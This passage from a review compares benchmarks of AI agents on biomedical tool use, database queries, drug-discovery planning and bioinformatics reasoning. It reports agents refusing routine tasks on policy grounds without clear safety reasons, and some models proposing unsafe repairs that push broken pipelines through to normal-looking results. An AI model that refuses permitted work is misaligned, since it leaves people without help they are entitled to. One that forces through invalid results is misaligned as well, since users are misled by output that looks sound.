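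Exact match has the opposite fault, because it can mark a sensible call as wrong. The goat question asked for "strong" linkage. The reference call set this as at least 0.5 on one standard measure of linkage, while the fine-tuned model used 0.8 on another. Neither number was in the question, because o3 had been instructed to replace thresholds with adjectives and leave out routine settings. A model can learn the benchmark's usual choices from thousands of training pairs, but a model given only the question has to guess. This probably explains part of the gap between 42.4% and 6.5%.

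Gao and colleagues also had two annotators compare final answers. The annotators preferred GPT-5.1 with the fine-tuned model's tool calls on 75.3% of questions and GPT-5.1 without tools on 6.3%. However, GPT-5.1 without tools was prompted to give its best plausible answer instead of admitting that it didn't know, so the comparison favours tools. The comparison also doesn't include GPT-5.1 making its own tool calls.

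### Why one call says little about a chain

Every BioTool question has a single call as its answer, so a model never has to decide whether it needs a tool, decide when to stop, or use an identifier from one result in the next call. Errors compound when a task needs several calls. If each call succeeded 97.8% of the time, independently and without retries, six in a row would succeed about 87% of the time. At Claude's 89.4%, the figure would be about 51%. Real agents can retry failed calls, which would raise both figures. But "success" here means only that the call returned something, and a plausible record for the wrong species would pass to the next step unnoticed. A one-call score could therefore exaggerate the effect of errors that produce a message while underestimating the effect of silent ones.

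### The 109 single-step tests

Kinas and colleagues also tested single steps, but they tested a whole agent, in which a coordinating model passes each question to a specialised component. Their 109 questions cover three layers:

- **Entities (33 questions):** for example, finding the Ensembl and ChEMBL identifiers for CD340, which is another name for HER2.
- **Retrieval (37 questions):** for example, giving the title of the paper with a certain PubMed number.
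- **Computation (39 questions):** for example, reporting how strongly a line of breast cancer cells depends on the gene PARP1.

GPT-4.1 graded each answer against an expert-checked one, and an answer passed only if it fell in the top band of a rubric. For an identifier question, every identifier had to be correct, with no contradictory extras. The table gives averages over three runs, with token use (roughly, the amount of text processed) for the whole set of questions.

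| System | Entities | Retrieval | Computation | All | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning | 40.9% | 26.1% | 20.5% | 28.5% | 0.06 million |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 67.7% | 40.0% | 30.8% | 45.1% | 0.45 million |
| CellType, another biomedical agent | 81.8% | 77.5% | 46.6% | 67.8% | 52.0 million |
| BioResearcher with GPT-5.4-mini | 77.8% | 74.8% | 91.5% | 81.7% | 3.0 million |
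| BioResearcher with GPT-5.4, low reasoning | 84.9% | 68.5% | 96.6% | 83.5% | 2.6 million |

With GPT-5.4 as its backbone, BioResearcher passed almost three times as many questions as GPT-5.4 alone, but used about 43 times as many tokens. CellType used about 20 times as many tokens as BioResearcher and still did worse overall, so using more tokens doesn't make up for a missing tool. BioResearcher has ready access to the cell-line data that the computation questions require. Its developers also wrote each question to test a function of one of its components, which gives it an advantage over agents with different tools.

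Kinas and colleagues don't score routing separately, but their tests give some evidence about it. Every question goes first to the coordinating model, which chooses a component to handle it, and a wrong choice would usually lead to a wrong answer. BioResearcher with GPT-5.4 failed only 3.4% of the computation questions, so it can rarely have sent them to the wrong component. It failed 31.5% of the retrieval questions, but the pass rate doesn't distinguish bad routing from a bad search. Each question also involves only one component, which makes routing easier than in a request that needs several in the right order.

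*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven agents select and operate biological tools and found them capable of initial interactions.

### Database queries with unstated rules

A tool call can have correct syntax and still return the wrong information. *BiomedSQL* (Koretsky, Willey and colleagues, 2025) tests for this error by having models translate questions about genes, drugs and brain diseases into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Experts wrote 40 questions and a correct query for each, and a program expanded the set to about 68,000 questions by substituting other genes, diseases and variants. The team tested models on 546 of them.

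One example question is which genetic variants are most significantly associated with Alzheimer's disease. The database has a table of 21.1 million results, each with a p-value, the probability of seeing so strong an association by chance. Geneticists use a cut-off of 5 × 10⁻⁸, because about a million of these results would pass the usual single-experiment cut-off of 0.05 by chance alone. Neither the question nor the layout of the database includes the stricter cut-off, so a newcomer might use 0.05.

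Queries about approved drugs can go wrong in a similar way. One table marks whether a drug is approved for any disease, and another gives the highest trial phase it has reached for each disease. Vismodegib, for example, is approved for basal cell carcinoma, but researchers have only tested it for medulloblastoma, a brain tumour. A query that used the general approval mark would wrongly list it as an approved medulloblastoma treatment.

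The main measure is execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the model's query returns the same results as the expert's. The right-hand column shows how often GPT-4o, acting as judge, accepted the answer the model wrote from its query results.

| System | Execution accuracy | Correct written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts, on a sample of questions | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| BMSQL agent with o3-mini | 62.6% | 83.1% |
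| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.4% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.1% | 81.8% |
| o3-mini | 53.5% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.5% | 75.3% |

BMSQL, the team's own agent, picks the relevant tables and columns, writes a general query and fixes any syntax errors. It then writes a second query with the statistical thresholds and compares the two sets of results before answering. This process raised o3-mini's execution accuracy by 9.1 points but used about ten times as many tokens. Letting the agent review its work and start again, for up to three passes, didn't improve accuracy, which was 61.7%.

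None of the queries from Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had a syntax error, so their incorrect queries all ran but returned the wrong rows. The leading models' most common mistake was choosing the wrong table, followed by omitting a threshold or using an incorrect one. Some models got thresholds wrong even when the prompt stated them. When Koretsky and colleagues doubled the number of tables from ten to twenty, o3-mini's scores fell by 7% to 10% with a single prompt but only 2% to 4% inside BMSQL. This suggests that choosing tables in a separate step is worthwhile.

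The written answers were right more often than the queries because a summary can still be correct when the query misses a few rows or returns extra ones. The right-hand column may be the fairer measure for a user who wants one fact, but execution accuracy matters more when an agent passes the rows to another step.

Results on the same questions also show the value of consulting a database. Koretsky, Willey and colleagues describe a companion test in *BiomedBench Suite* in which models give open-ended answers without writing queries. The most accurate model answered only 51% of the questions correctly. The most cautious model declined to answer in 75% of the cases where it lacked a correct answer, but it was right on only 24% of the questions. The two tests may not have used the same models, so the comparison is rough.

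### How TxAgent chooses from 211 tools

Descriptions of a few dozen tools fit easily into a prompt, but descriptions of several hundred may not. TxAgent (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) was built to answer questions about drugs and treatment, and has 211 tools in a registry called ToolUniverse. Most of them look up drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or links between diseases, targets and drugs. The agent runs on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 85,340 worked examples.

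When TxAgent lacks a suitable tool, it writes a short description of what it needs. A second model, ToolRAG, converts this description into an embedding, compares it with the embeddings of all the tool descriptions and returns the closest matches, ten by default. TxAgent chooses one and writes the arguments for the call. After reading the result, it can call another tool, search for tools again or answer.

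In one example, TxAgent had to determine whether a child with a muscle-wasting disease could take the drug Duvyzat. It first chose a tool that finds drug names from a description of their use in children, and got nothing useful. It searched the registry again and found a tool with almost the same name that does the reverse, taking a drug name and returning the label's section on children. That section showed that the drug is suitable from the age of six. A test that scored only the first call would have counted the attempt as a failure.

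Gao and colleagues tested TxAgent on five sets of questions based on drugs that the FDA approved in 2024, which they had kept out of its training data. The main set, DrugPC, has 3,168 questions about topics such as dosage and side effects. Two more sets replace the drug names with brand or generic names, and a fourth replaces them with descriptions. The last, TreatmentPC, has 456 questions about choosing a treatment for a particular patient.

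TxAgent scored 93.8% on DrugPC with answer options and 92.1% when it had to write an answer before seeing them. Switching between brand and generic names made almost no difference. When descriptions replaced the drug names, it chose the right option on 90.4% of questions but both identified the drug and answered correctly on only 56.5%, so many questions evidently didn't require knowing which drug they were about. On TreatmentPC it scored 86.8% with options and 75.0% without.

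GPT-4o scored 76.4% on DrugPC with answer options, but it had no tools and the drugs were new. A fairer comparison for TxAgent is with two other models that Gao and colleagues gave full access to ToolUniverse, both fine-tuned for tool use from the same Llama model. These models gave no valid answer to about 60% of the questions. They often picked the wrong tool or repeated their first call until they ran out of steps. TxAgent still had an advantage, because its training examples used these tools and its tools retrieve the FDA documents that the questions came from.

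More tools improved accuracy up to a point. TxAgent scored 78.4% on DrugPC with a tenth of its tool registry and 93.8% with the full registry. *ToolUniverse* (2025) describes a later, open version of the registry that any model can use, with plain-language tool descriptions and defined argument types. In *CureAgent*, Xie and Zhang (2025) moved TxAgent from the original registry to one with more than 600 tools, and its accuracy on a question set other than DrugPC fell from 92.0% to 87.5%. They attribute the drop to the number of tools, but TxAgent had been trained on the original 211, so unfamiliar descriptions could also explain it. Testing TxAgent with 400 irrelevant but familiar-looking tools would help separate the two causes.

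### Results from CURE-Bench

CURE-Bench, a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, tested similar skills on a larger scale. Zitnik Lab's *CUREBench* (2025) reports 398 teams and 3,383 submissions. NeurIPS's *CURE-Bench* page describes two tracks, one for models that rely on internal knowledge and one for agents with external tools. A system of several AI agents generated the questions, which cover treatment choice, drug safety and new uses for existing drugs.

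The final test set had 2,491 questions, according to Cofala, Schrader and colleagues (2025), in *MedAI*. About 59% asked for a free answer first and a choice among options afterwards, 31% were ordinary multiple-choice questions and the rest were fully open. Xie and Zhang, whose system came second in the tool track according to June01's *CureAgent* page on GitHub, report these scores on it:

| System | Score |
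|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no tools | 63.1% |
| TxAgent | 69.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no tools | 71.0% |
| One TxAgent run, with Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the evidence | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with web search | 81.3% |
| Thirty TxAgent runs in three groups, each with its own Gemini reader | 81.4% |
| The same, with web search for the readers | 83.8% |

TxAgent's score of 69.3% is well below its scores on its developers' own tests. Xie and Zhang examined 73 of its wrong answers on the competition's practice questions and attributed 65.8% of them to failures of reasoning or retrieval. In most of those, TxAgent had already found enough evidence but gave an answer it didn't support. Another 19.2% were answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

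Their system therefore uses TxAgent to call the tools and gather evidence, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger general model, as a reader to interpret that evidence. With one run of each, this added 5.4 points to TxAgent's score. Increasing to thirty TxAgent runs and three readers added another 6.7 points, so repetition contributed at least as much to the final result as splitting the work did. Gemini 3 Pro, which came out after the competition, nearly matched the final result with only a web search.

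Cofala and colleagues found that TxAgent repeated calls because it had used the wrong argument names, and that it sometimes chose a poor tool when ToolRAG had offered a better one. They added a tool that returns a drug's full label from DailyMed, a US government site, whereas the existing tools returned one section at a time. The new tool improved TxAgent's accuracy because one call could replace several, but it also gave the model much more text to read.

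Longer evidence may be harder for an agent to use. Xie and Zhang report that TxAgent's accuracy fell from 94% to about 88% when its reasoning ran beyond 12,000 tokens. They attribute the drop to irrelevant material, but question difficulty could also explain it, because harder questions take more tool calls and so produce longer reasoning. Giving TxAgent the same questions with and without the irrelevant material would show how much of the drop comes from length alone.

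## Planning a task of many steps

Besides making each tool call correctly, an agent has to decide which calls to make and in what order. *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* (2026), a review of agents that analyse biological data, describes this planning as turning a biological objective into "an ordered and revisable computational plan".

In one multi-step task from Akyürek and colleagues, the agent must first search PubChem, a public database of chemicals, for open-access papers published in the first half of 2025 on inhibitors of the cancer-causing protein KRAS G12D. It must then find the compound in those papers that is most potent against A549 lung cancer cells and report five of its chemical properties.

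The agent has to split this request into ordered steps, since it can't calculate anything until it has chosen a compound. It has to apply every restriction until the end, because a compound from a July paper, or one most potent against some other cell line, would be a wrong answer. It also has to change its plan if its first search finds too little.

Of the three agents that tried this task, only Gemini CLI found the compound. It reworded its literature search several times before settling on an answer, and did the same on two other open-ended tasks that only it solved. Gemini CLI averaged about 47 actions per task and Codex about 42, so Akyürek and colleagues attribute its success more to how it used its actions than to how many it took. Three tasks are too few to show that Gemini CLI is generally better at revising its approach.

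### How DrugDiscoveryBench is built

Akyürek and colleagues ran a 66-task trial as a pilot for DrugDiscoveryBench, the 82-task set that includes the SMO question. Each task starts from a real item, such as a patent or a protein structure, and has one answer that a grader can check, usually a number, a molecule or a short table. The tasks cover seven kinds of work, from mining patents to ranking compounds by how tightly they bind a protein. The largest group, 34 tasks, belongs to hit-to-lead, the stage in which chemists turn a compound with some activity into one worth developing. The benchmark stops before toxicology and clinical work.

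Scale Labs gives the length of a task as 3 to 12 steps, counting the steps in an expert's solution. Agents take many more actions, because a single expert step such as "filter the compounds" can require several searches and some code. Task lengths cluster around two values, one for short lookups followed by a calculation and one for longer pipelines.

The expert who writes a task also writes a playbook of the steps and tools for solving it. A second expert reviews the task, a program checks it for flaws, and the team assesses whether the playbook makes the task solvable. Scale Labs drops tasks that it can't make robust.

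The agents are general coding agents with no special preparation for biology. They use the environment's 226 biomedical functions as an ordinary Python library, so an agent can pass the output of one function to the next within a single program. It can also write its own code instead of using the library.

### Scores in mid-2026

The table shows each model's best pass rate on Scale Labs' leaderboard, averaged over three runs.

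| Model | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.6% ± 4.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.0% ± 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.8% ± 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.9% ± 4.6 |
| GLM 5.2 | 36.2% ± 3.7 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 35.3% ± 2.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.7% ± 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% ± 0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.3% ± 3.2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 29.3% ± 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.7% ± 6.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 22.8% ± 4.6 |

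The gap between first and third place is about four tasks, and Scale Labs ranks the top three models as joint first. (It also quotes 47.2% for Opus 4.8 in a different harness, but its own table gives 45.1%.) The leaders differ more in which tasks they solve. Tu and Qu (2026), in *DrugDiscoveryBench proves LLMs are not all you need for drug discovery*, report that Gemini solved the most structural tasks, GPT-5.5 led on database screening and patents, and Opus led on target identification and genetics. They recommend sending each task to the model best at that kind of work. But there are only 82 tasks in seven categories, so a lead in one category may be only one or two tasks.

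These scores are probably out of date. Scale Labs estimates that a new generation of models scores 8 to 20 points higher on this benchmark, and the table includes no models released since the middle of 2026. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1*, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a similar benchmark of agentic scientific research, compared with 24.7% for Fable 5 and 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.1 may well solve more than half of DrugDiscoveryBench, but the size of a gain on one benchmark can't be inferred from a gain on another.

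### How errors compound

A pass rate near 50% can hide a high success rate on each step. Suppose that every step has the same chance *p* of success, that steps succeed or fail independently, and that one failure ruins the answer. A task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. For GPT-5.5 and a task of average length, 6.3 steps:

*p*^6.3 = 0.516, so *p* = 0.516^(1/6.3) ≈ 0.90

If the agent got each step right 90% of the time, it would solve about 73% of three-step tasks (0.90³) and 28% of twelve-step tasks (0.90¹²). Raising the per-step rate to 95% would let it solve about 54% of twelve-step tasks and 72% of tasks of average length.

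The results agree with this model on one point, that long tasks are harder. Akyürek and colleagues found that the tasks all three agents failed were consistently the longest, and Siegel reports trouble at seven or eight dependent steps. In the pilot, at least one agent solved 28 of the 35 tasks on protein structures and chemical calculations, but only 15 of the 28 on database screening, molecular biology and patents, which tend to need longer chains. But the chemistry tasks also leave fewer choices between the data and the answer, so the kind of work may explain part of the difference. Comparing long and short tasks of the same kind would help separate the effect of length from that of the kind of work.

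The assumption of independence fits the results less well. Scale Labs reports that every setting it counted, meaning one model at one level of reasoning effort, failed the same 18 of the 82 tasks. Suppose twelve settings each had a 25% chance of passing any given task, close to the score of the weakest model in the table. If their failures were independent, all twelve would fail on about 3% of tasks (0.75¹²), or two or three of the 82. The actual number is about seven times as high, so the failures must be concentrated in particular tasks.

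This suggests that some tasks contain a step that nearly every agent gets wrong, while others consist of steps that agents almost always get right. In one pilot task, for example, all three agents counted no internal hydrogen bonds in a molecule that has one. The 28% estimate would be much too high for a twelve-step task that includes such a step and too low for one made up of routine steps. Agents can evidently manage a long task when its steps are familiar. *BioAgent Bench*, which tests common analyses such as measuring gene activity from RNA, found that agents built on leading models can complete pipelines of several steps and often produce the requested files reliably.

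Agents can also notice a mistake and go back, so the rule that one failure ruins the answer does not always hold. Some failures are refusals or timeouts rather than errors at a particular step. The 90% is therefore best read as a rough average.

### How the runs go wrong

Scale Labs attributes most failures to agents dropping a restriction partway through a task or misunderstanding which form of the data to use. The clearest case of a dropped restriction is the melanoma task, in which three agents counted variants for every disease. The task's author attributed the error to the agents losing track of the question's subject, not to faulty biological reasoning.

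The second kind of failure occurred in a task to find the electric charge of an HIV drug compound bound to its target, the enzyme reverse transcriptase. The public record for such a structure describes the compound twice. A dictionary entry gives an idealised molecule, usually drawn without a charge, and the coordinate file lists the atoms as they sit in the protein, where the surroundings can change the charge. Claude Code found the right compound, but read 0 from a dictionary field called "formal charge" and stopped. Codex and Gemini CLI downloaded the coordinate file and added up the atoms' charges, which gave the correct answer of −1.

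That task also shows why skipped steps are hard to spot. Claude Code never opened the coordinate file, and its answer was wrong. The expert's solution also includes a step that predicts the charge from the acidity at which the crystal formed. Codex and Gemini CLI skipped that step and still got full marks, but the same omission might have produced a wrong answer with another compound. Siegel describes a related fault in which an agent takes a shortcut that discards evidence it should have used.

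Some failures are refusals rather than planning errors. In the pilot, Claude Code declined 5 of the 66 tasks on policy grounds, including one on HIV reverse transcriptase, one on a coronavirus protein and two on competitors' patents. Akyürek and colleagues found no clear safety reason for these refusals, since the tasks asked for routine analysis of published data. Claude Code did answer the charge question, which concerns the same HIV enzyme.

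In the full benchmark, Opus 4.8 lost five or six tasks per setting to mistaken refusals. Its 46.8% score corresponds to about 38 solved tasks, or about half of the 76 or 77 it attempted, which would put it level with Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Same Biology, Different Scores* found that giving a model a tool interface can trigger refusals in biology tests, and that these refusals disappear when the tools are removed. Refusals may also complicate tests of newer models. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

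### Giving agents the expert's method

To find out whether agents fail at planning a task or at carrying out the plan, Scale Labs gave Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the expert's playbook along with the question. The playbook listed the steps and tools but not the answer, so the agent still had to run every query and calculation. In the pilot, the playbook allowed an agent to find the molecular formula of a compound bound to a digestive enzyme and to complete a design for an engineered virus. Every agent had failed both tasks without it.

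Scale Labs has published three totals that seem to conflict. At least one setting solved 64 of the 82 tasks without help. With the playbook, at least one of the three agents solved 76. The benchmark paper's abstract reports that rerunning unsolved tasks with the expert's method brought the total to 80.

The totals are consistent if 80 counts every task that some agent solved, with or without the playbook. Agents would then have solved 16 of the 18 previously unsolved tasks with the playbook, and 64 + 16 = 80. The 76 tasks solved with the playbook would be those 16 plus 60 of the original 64. The other four would be tasks that some agent solved without the playbook but none of the three solved with it. This could easily happen, because the unaided total covers many more attempts and so includes more lucky ones. This explanation is a reconstruction from the totals, but it doesn't require any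 of them to be wrong.

It also changes how large the playbook's effect looks. Tu and Qu contrast agents that passed "only about half the tasks" on their own with the 76 of 82 tasks that at least one of three agents passed with the playbook. The first figure is for a single agent, so the two are not directly comparable. The combined figure without help is 64 tasks (78%), so the playbook raised it by about 15 percentage points, to 93%. The true effect on these three agents is probably larger, because the 64 tasks include some that only other models or settings solved. Pass rates for each agent with and without the playbook would measure it better.

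Luck probably doesn't explain the 16 rescued tasks, since every setting had already failed them. But Scale Labs checked during construction that tasks were solvable with the playbook. If it repaired or dropped those that weren't, that check partly explains the high success rate with the playbook.

### Whether the playbook supplies only a plan

Scale Labs concludes that the agents' main weakness is planning. Akyürek and colleagues also argue that the agents have enough domain knowledge but lack the ability to plan a workflow and keep track of every constraint. Tu and Qu, who helped create the benchmark, attribute the same improvement to "human expertise". Their company, Phylo, has a commercial interest in that explanation because it sells software that captures scientists' expertise for agents to use. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, since an agent that plans badly may need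 better training or a better harness, while one that lacks knowledge needs information from someone who has it.

A playbook can supply both reminders and missing facts. For the melanoma task, an instruction to count only melanoma variants would repeat part of the question, so any improvement would come from reminding the agent. For the HIV compound, an instruction to add up the charges in the coordinate file would show the agent which record describes the bound molecule. Claude Code needed that fact, and a better-organised plan would not have provided it.

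The playbook may also clarify the question. In the Parkinson's task, Codex took "small molecules" to include metal ions in a protein structure. An expert's instruction to search a compound database would rule out that interpretation. An agent that succeeded after reading that instruction would have learned what the author meant rather than how to plan.

The playbook experiment therefore shows that agents can carry out most of these tasks once somebody has made the important choices for them, but not how many of those choices were about planning. Scale Labs could test this by giving one group of agents only a list of the question's restrictions, another the order of the steps without any tools, and another the tools without the order. If the list of restrictions alone fixed most of the failures, the main problem would be keeping track of the question, and a simple checklist might fix it.

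### FlowBench's test of plans

*FlowBench*, by Alina Kurjan and Adam Cribbs of the company Entelo Bio, comes closer to separating these causes because it grades the plan itself. It tests 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on bioinformatics workflows, with three runs each. (An unrelated benchmark, *FlowBench* (2024), covers jobs such as hotel reception.)

In the planning part, some prompts name the software to use. In one, the model must measure gene activity with a program called kallisto and then test for differences between samples. Other prompts give only the data and the goal, such as a table of genes whose activity differs between treated and untreated samples. A plan passes only if it fully reproduces one of the valid tool combinations that Kurjan and Cribbs specified in advance.

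Cribbs reports in *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?* that most models scored at or near 100% on standard prompts that named the tools. Without the names, every model scored between 44% and 57%, including the most expensive, which cost about 792 times as much to run as the cheapest. Leading models can evidently arrange known tools into a workflow, so a hint that names the tools, as Scale Labs' playbooks do, could remove much of the difficulty without teaching an agent about the order of steps.

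Cribbs sees the narrow range as a limit on models' ability to work out a method from a biological goal, and doubts that larger models will overcome it. The narrow range could instead come from the scoring rule. Bioinformaticians often have several reasonable tools for the same job, and a model that chose a sound combination missing from the list would fail. If the list were too short, models of very different ability would all lose marks on the same prompts, and Cribbs reports a block of prompts that every model failed for choosing the wrong tools. Running the rejected plans, or asking other bioinformaticians to judge them, would show how many were really wrong.

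Kurjan and Cribbs also removed parts of their harness, FlowAgent, to see which ones improved the plans. The most important part was a dependency graph, a list of steps that records which earlier steps each one needs. Without it, structural completeness fell to zero, although this may be partly because a plan has to state its dependencies to count as complete. With the graph and an extra pass in which the model looked for anything missing, completeness rose by 30.3 points to 100%.

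Completeness fell by 23.7 points with a different kind of check, in which a program found a fault in the plan and the model tried again in the same conversation. The faulty plan may have misled the model on its second attempt, because it was still in the text the model was reading. Giving the model only the question and a description of the fault in a new conversation would test that explanation.

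### When a step can't be repaired

FlowBench also tests what happens when a step fails. Kurjan and Cribbs broke pipelines on purpose, for example by cutting a data file short or leaving it empty. When the fault cannot be fixed, the agent should stop and report it. Forcing the pipeline to finish is dangerous because the user then gets a normal-looking result from invalid data.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best on these faults, correctly refusing to continue in 75% of cases and never proposing an unsafe repair. o3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite proposed unsafe repairs in half of cases, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 42%. Models built for extended reasoning were among the least safe, so more reasoning did not reliably help them recognise a fault that could not be repaired.

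The same models behaved more cautiously when interpreting finished results. They scored roughly 74% to 80% on multiple-choice questions, and every model declined the questions that the evidence couldn't answer. Cribbs concludes that declining a question and halting a pipeline are separate skills. He recommends checking files with ordinary software outside the model, so that an agent can't approve its own faulty repair.

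## Reasoning from evidence to a biological conclusion

An agent can plan well, run every step and still draw the wrong conclusion from what it finds. The table illustrates four kinds of reasoning using basal cell carcinoma and vismodegib, a drug that blocks the protein smoothened, and gives a test of each.

| Kind of reasoning | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a stated fact | Which protein does vismodegib block? | LitQA3 and the one-hop questions in BioHopR |
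| Joining facts | Which drug acts on a protein linked to basal cell carcinoma? | The two-hop questions in BioHopR |
| Inferring from data | Do these gene-activity measurements show an overactive Hedgehog pathway? | BixBench and BioMysteryBench |
| Weighing conflicting evidence | A drug shrinks tumours in mice but not in a small trial. Should a larger trial go ahead? | LifeSciBench |

Looking up information in running text is the easiest of these for current models, and the best model scored 85.1% on LitQA3. Scores on the other tests don't fall steadily down the table because the tests also differ in their models, tools and scoring.

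### Two linked questions

Kim, Abdulle and Wu built BioHopR in 2025 from PrimeKG, a knowledge graph that links diseases, drugs, proteins and phenotypes (observable traits, such as symptoms). BioHopR has 7,630 items, each a pair of questions. The one-hop question depends on a single link in the graph. The two-hop question depends on a chain of two links and doesn't name the entity in the middle, called the bridge. For example, it might name a drug and ask for a disease related to a protein that the drug is related to, so the agent has to work out the protein.

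*SSE-Bio* (Meng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent of the same name and 13 other systems on about 2,290 of the pairs. It measures precision, counting an answer as correct if its name matched one in the answer key or if the embeddings of the two names had a similarity above 0.9. The table gives results for five of the systems, first for questions that require one answer and then for questions that require several.

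| System | One-hop | Two-hop | Both right | One-hop, several answers | Two-hop, several answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSE-Bio | 47.2% | 21.4% | 16.5% | 38.4% | 16.2% |
| Biomni | 39.1% | 15.3% | 10.5% | 30.6% | 11.4% |
| STELLA | 38.9% | 14.9% | 10.0% | 30.1% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.9% | 14.6% | 7.8% | 25.5% | 10.7% |
| AMG-RAG | 28.1% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 19.3% | 6.6% |

Every system scored less than half as high on two-hop questions as on one-hop questions. When SSE-Bio got a one-hop question right, it also got the linked two-hop question right only 35% of the time (16.5 out of 47.2).

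The pairs also reveal correct answers that may rest on faulty reasoning. SSE-Bio got 21.4% of the two-hop questions right, but it got both questions right in only 16.5% of pairs. In another 4.9% of pairs, it answered the two-hop question correctly but missed the easier one. These cases make up nearly a quarter of its correct two-hop answers. Some may be sound, since a drug and a disease can be connected through more than one protein, but others are probably lucky guesses.

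Meng and colleagues describe a question that named an experimental compound and asked for a disease related to a gene or protein associated with it. The correct intermediate gene was FOLH1. STELLA instead chose AR, the androgen receptor, which has a well-known role in prostate cancer, but found nothing connecting it to the compound. It answered "prostate carcinoma", which the answer key accepts. Scoring only the final answer would give STELLA full credit even though the first step of its reasoning was unsupported. The key accepts 11 diseases for this question, including schizophrenia and anxiety disorder, which makes it easier to be right by chance.

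In one type of chain, from a phenotype through a disease to a drug, SSE-Bio scored higher at two hops (15.1%) than at one (11.5%), as did STELLA. Many diseases share a symptom and one drug may treat several of them, so an agent can probably name an acceptable drug without settling on one disease. On chains from a drug through a disease to a protein, however, SSE-Bio's score fell from 50.7% at one hop to 13.2% at two.

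Better retrieval barely improved SSE-Bio's two-hop score, which rose from 21.4% to 22.3% when Meng and colleagues gave the agent ideal facts from the graph. An agent with the right facts should do far better. Either it failed to use them or the matching rule rejected reasonable answers, and the scores don't show which. The team's audit of SSE-Bio's failures on a different set of hard biomedical questions gives some support to the first explanation. In 31.2% of those failures, the agent had relevant evidence but drew the wrong inference, while missing evidence accounted for 24.6%.

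The absolute scores are probably out of date, because SSE-Bio used Gemini 2.5 Pro to plan and criticise and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to carry out the plan. Replacing Gemini with GPT-5.5 barely changed the two-hop score, which was 20.8%, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet still carried out the plan. SSE-Bio outperformed the other agents partly because the component that decides what it retrieves had been trained on other BioHopR questions.

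### BixBench and its ceiling

In BioHopR, the links already exist in a database. BixBench instead gives an agent data files and a question, and the agent has to explore the data, write analysis code and interpret the output. In a typical problem, the agent would receive gene-activity counts from treated and untreated cells and have to determine how many genes the treatment affected.

Two models from 2024 scored roughly 15% to 21% on BixBench. By May 2026, Kinas and colleagues had reported scores near 90% on BixBench-Verified-50, a 50-question subset with rechecked answers. BioResearcher and CellType each averaged 89.3% over three runs, and Claude Code, given a list of suitable software packages, averaged 90.0%. The subset and the full benchmark aren't directly comparable, and scores also vary with the harness each paper uses, but these differences are too small to explain the whole gain.

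The leading agents miss only about five of the 50 questions, so the test can hardly separate them. One question is worth two points, which is more than the gap between first and last among them. The misses also cluster in human biology. BioResearcher got 18 of the 22 questions on that subject right in every run, which implies an average of about 95% on the other 28. *LifeSciBench* describes BixBench as "mostly saturated".

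Good analysis alone may not get an agent to 100%. In the gene-activity example, a scientist could reasonably either discard or keep genes with very low counts before testing for differences. The two choices give different totals, but the answer key can contain only one. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) raises this objection to BixBench, whose answers depend on a series of choices by an individual scientist.

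Published studies can also disagree about the same question. Anthropic gives the example of metformin, a common diabetes drug that works better for some patients than others. In 2011, a study reported a genetic variant that predicted who would respond, and the result held in two groups of patients. In 2012, researchers tested the variant in people at risk of diabetes and found no effect. An analysis that pooled five groups, also from 2012, found a smaller effect than the 2011 study. A benchmark that used any one of these conclusions as its answer key would have marked a careful agent wrong for reaching another.

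BaisBench has 193 questions on single-cell data. Its answers come from the conclusions of 41 published studies, so it has a similar weakness. An incomplete answer with no wrong choices gets half marks. Kinas and colleagues report mean scores of 0.76 out of 1 for both BioResearcher and Claude Code, and 0.64 for CellType, so agents still have some room to improve on it.

### Questions with a definite answer

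BioMysteryBench avoids the problem by using questions about things that an experimenter controlled or confirmed separately, so the correct answer is the same whatever method the agent uses. The agent might receive RNA data from altered and normal cells and have to name the gene that researchers disabled. In another question, it must identify a patient's virus, which a separate laboratory test has already established. In others, it must determine which two DNA samples came from the parents of a third sample's donor, or which organ a set of cells came from.

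Each of the 99 questions came with a code notebook, written by the question's author, showing that the data contain the signal needed to answer it. Showing this is easier than answering the question, because the author can start from the answer and look for its traces in the data. The agent, which is graded only on its final answer, starts with standard bioinformatics tools and can install others and download reference data from sites such as NCBI and Ensembl.

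Anthropic had up to five experts attempt each question. The 76 questions that at least one expert solved form the "human-solvable" set. Staff removed four faulty questions from the rest, and the remaining 23 form the "human-difficult" set. The table combines scores from Anthropic, The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*.

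| Model | Human-solvable | Human-difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.8% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.4% | 23.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.1% | 43.5% |

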